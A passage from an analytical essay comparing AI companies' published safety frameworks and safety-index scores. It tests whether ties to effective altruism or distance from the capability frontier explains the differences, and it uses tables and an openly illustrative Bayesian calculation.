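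Keeping weights closed doesn't guarantee a better record, either. Alibaba offers its best model only through its own service, while Z.ai has published the weights of its flagships. Yet the two companies' safety scores are almost identical. xAI's leading models are also closed. Open weights may make a company reluctant to set limits on release, but they explain little about which companies test for dangerous abilities.

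Amazon is a useful case because cloud companies' customers resemble Mistral's in some ways. In December 2024 its Nova Pro model scored 124 on the ECI, below the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and 19 points below OpenAI's o1. Amazon nevertheless published a framework a few months later that covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research and includes eight of METR's nine elements.

Amazon shows that a company can sell mainly to businesses, trail the frontier by more than a year and still write a fairly complete framework. Like Mistral, it had promised one in Seoul. It is also a major investor in Anthropic, which gave it unusually easy access to a developer that had already done this work. Whether that counts as an effective-altruist tie depends on how much weight one gives to indirect influence through a business partner.

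### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI compared

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI provide the best comparison in the data, because their most capable models were within one point of each other on the ECI. All three are large American-owned developers with access to a lot of computing power. Their safety scores were 2.01, 1.32 and 0.65, which suggests that capability alone does not determine safety practice.

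Google DeepMind has the strongest ties to effective altruism of the three. It is based in London, Jaan Tallinn was an early investor, and its safety researchers have long worked alongside people from the movement. It has also published far more research on extreme risks than Meta or xAI, as the effective-altruist explanation predicts.

Meta has fewer ties to effective altruism, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for many years, publicly rejected the idea that AI threatens humanity. Meta nevertheless says in its framework that it will stop developing a model that reaches the critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk. The framework's threat scenarios are specific, and one involves a small group with little or moderate skill carrying out complex biological laboratory work.

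Meta's safety record also changed as its models improved. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was about a year behind the leaders on the ECI, but a year later Muse Spark was about three months behind. Between the two latest editions of the safety index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the Future of Life Institute credited it with more detailed threat modelling and a reward scheme covering catastrophic risks. There is no obvious sign that many effective altruists joined the company over that time.

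That supports the distance explanation, but other things changed too. American and European legal deadlines were approaching, and Meta had moved from open weights to a closed flagship model, which gives it more safeguards to describe and more reason to describe them.

xAI moved in the opposite direction. It fell from fourth place to seventh while its models remained competitive. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) still counted it, under its new name SpaceXAI, among six developers with a model above 50 on its index. xAI's framework does name loss of control and set numerical thresholds. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

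It is hard to say how many ties xAI has. Elon Musk has warned about AI catastrophe for more than a decade and gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. The company's leadership therefore had access to the ideas, but the company apparently had few employees whose job was to act on them. xAI fits the effective-altruist explanation well if ties mean safety staff, but it is a clear counterexample if they include donations and a worried chief executive.

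### Ties and distance together

The next table sorts companies by their ties to effective altruism and their distance from the frontier. "Close" means within about six months of the leader on the ECI. The numbers are average scores on the safety index, which did not grade the companies in italics.

| | Close to the frontier | Further behind |
|---|---|---|
| More ties | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind: 2.32 | None clearly; perhaps *Magic* or *G42* |
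| Fewer ties | Meta, xAI: 0.99 | Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral: 0.64; *Naver, LG, Sakana AI, Aleph Alpha, Amazon* |

Among companies close to the frontier, those with more ties score 1.3 points higher on average. Among companies with fewer ties, those close to the frontier score about 0.35 points higher. Ties therefore appear to matter more than distance, but the second figure depends heavily on Meta and xAI, whose scores differ by 0.67. The line between close and distant companies is also arbitrary, since Alibaba is only one ECI point behind xAI.

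The most serious gap in the comparison is the near absence of companies with many effective altruists and a weak model. Such a company would distinguish between the two explanations, because the effective-altruist explanation predicts extensive safety work there and the distance explanation predicts little. Magic's ties to effective altruism are too uncertain for it to serve as a test, and G42 had outside help with its text but is not known to have many effective altruists on its staff.

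Anthropic was somewhat behind the leader in September 2023, when it published its first framework, which others copied. Its best model, Claude 2, scored 119 on the ECI, while the two versions of GPT-4 available by then scored 126 and 122. This is only modest evidence that Anthropic's concern about safety came before it reached the frontier, because it was never far behind and expected to catch up.

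Neither ties to effective altruism nor distance from the frontier explains the differences within the bottom-right cell. Naver, Amazon, Mistral and Z.ai all promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Naver, which had few ties and a model well behind the American leaders, named loss of control as a risk in 2024, and Amazon, at a similar distance, wrote about automated AI research. Mistral and Z.ai published nothing. Something else must have mattered, such as how seriously each company took a public promise or how much its home government cared.

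### What Mistral's record adds

Mistral's thin record does little to separate the two explanations, as some invented probabilities illustrate. Suppose a company like Mistral would have a thin record 90% of the time if ties to effective altruism drive safety practice, and 85% of the time if distance from the frontier does.

Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of these probabilities, which here is 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would end up 51% confident in the ties explanation. Five independent companies with the same record would raise that only to 57%, and the real five are not independent and do not have equally thin records.

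| Finding | Probability if ties matter | Probability if distance matters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral has a thin record | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| xAI has a thin record near the frontier | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| Naver names loss of control in 2024 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

xAI is more informative because the two explanations make different predictions about it. With these numbers, xAI and Mistral together would raise confidence in ties to about 71%. Someone who counts Musk's views and donations as strong ties would reduce the 0.70 to perhaps 0.30, and xAI's contribution would disappear. Naver's 2024 framework surprises both explanations equally, so it favours neither.

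Mistral's record is much stronger evidence against the idea that Chinese companies do less safety work simply because they are Chinese. If being a Western company were enough to produce extensive safety work, the chance of a record as thin as Mistral's might be only 20%. The ratio would then be 4.5, and someone who began undecided between ties and being Western would become 82% confident in ties. The record is little help in deciding which of the remaining differences matters.

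### Whether ties helped create the frontier

A defender of the effective-altruist explanation can object that distance from the frontier is not a rival explanation. People worried about advanced AI helped found and fund the companies that now lead. If those ties helped the companies reach the frontier, and being there led them to do more safety work, then the ties increased safety work indirectly. Comparing only companies with equally good models would leave out this indirect effect.

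Customers and regulators, too, may now expect thresholds and tests of whether models can help build weapons because people close to effective altruism developed these practices first.

This argument is plausible for Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety. It is weaker as a general account of how companies reach the frontier. Meta and xAI got there mainly with money, chips and experienced researchers, and Chinese companies came within several months of the frontier with almost no visible ties to effective altruism. DeepMind's founders were discussing the dangers of advanced AI before the movement had a name.

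Being at the frontier may also create ties to effective altruism. Someone who believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe has good reason to apply to the company most likely to build it, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have attracted effective altruists partly because they were leading. If so, anyone who compares developers and credits all the leaders' safety work to these ties will overstate their effect.

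Mistral may soon provide a better test. Its chief executive told CNBC that the company had been raising capital for the computing power to train "bigger and more powerful models", as Constantin reported. If Mistral catches up and begins publishing weapons tests and thresholds without hiring from the movement, distance will look like the better explanation for its present record, although EU law could produce the same change. Distance will no longer be a good explanation if Mistral still publishes neither after catching up.
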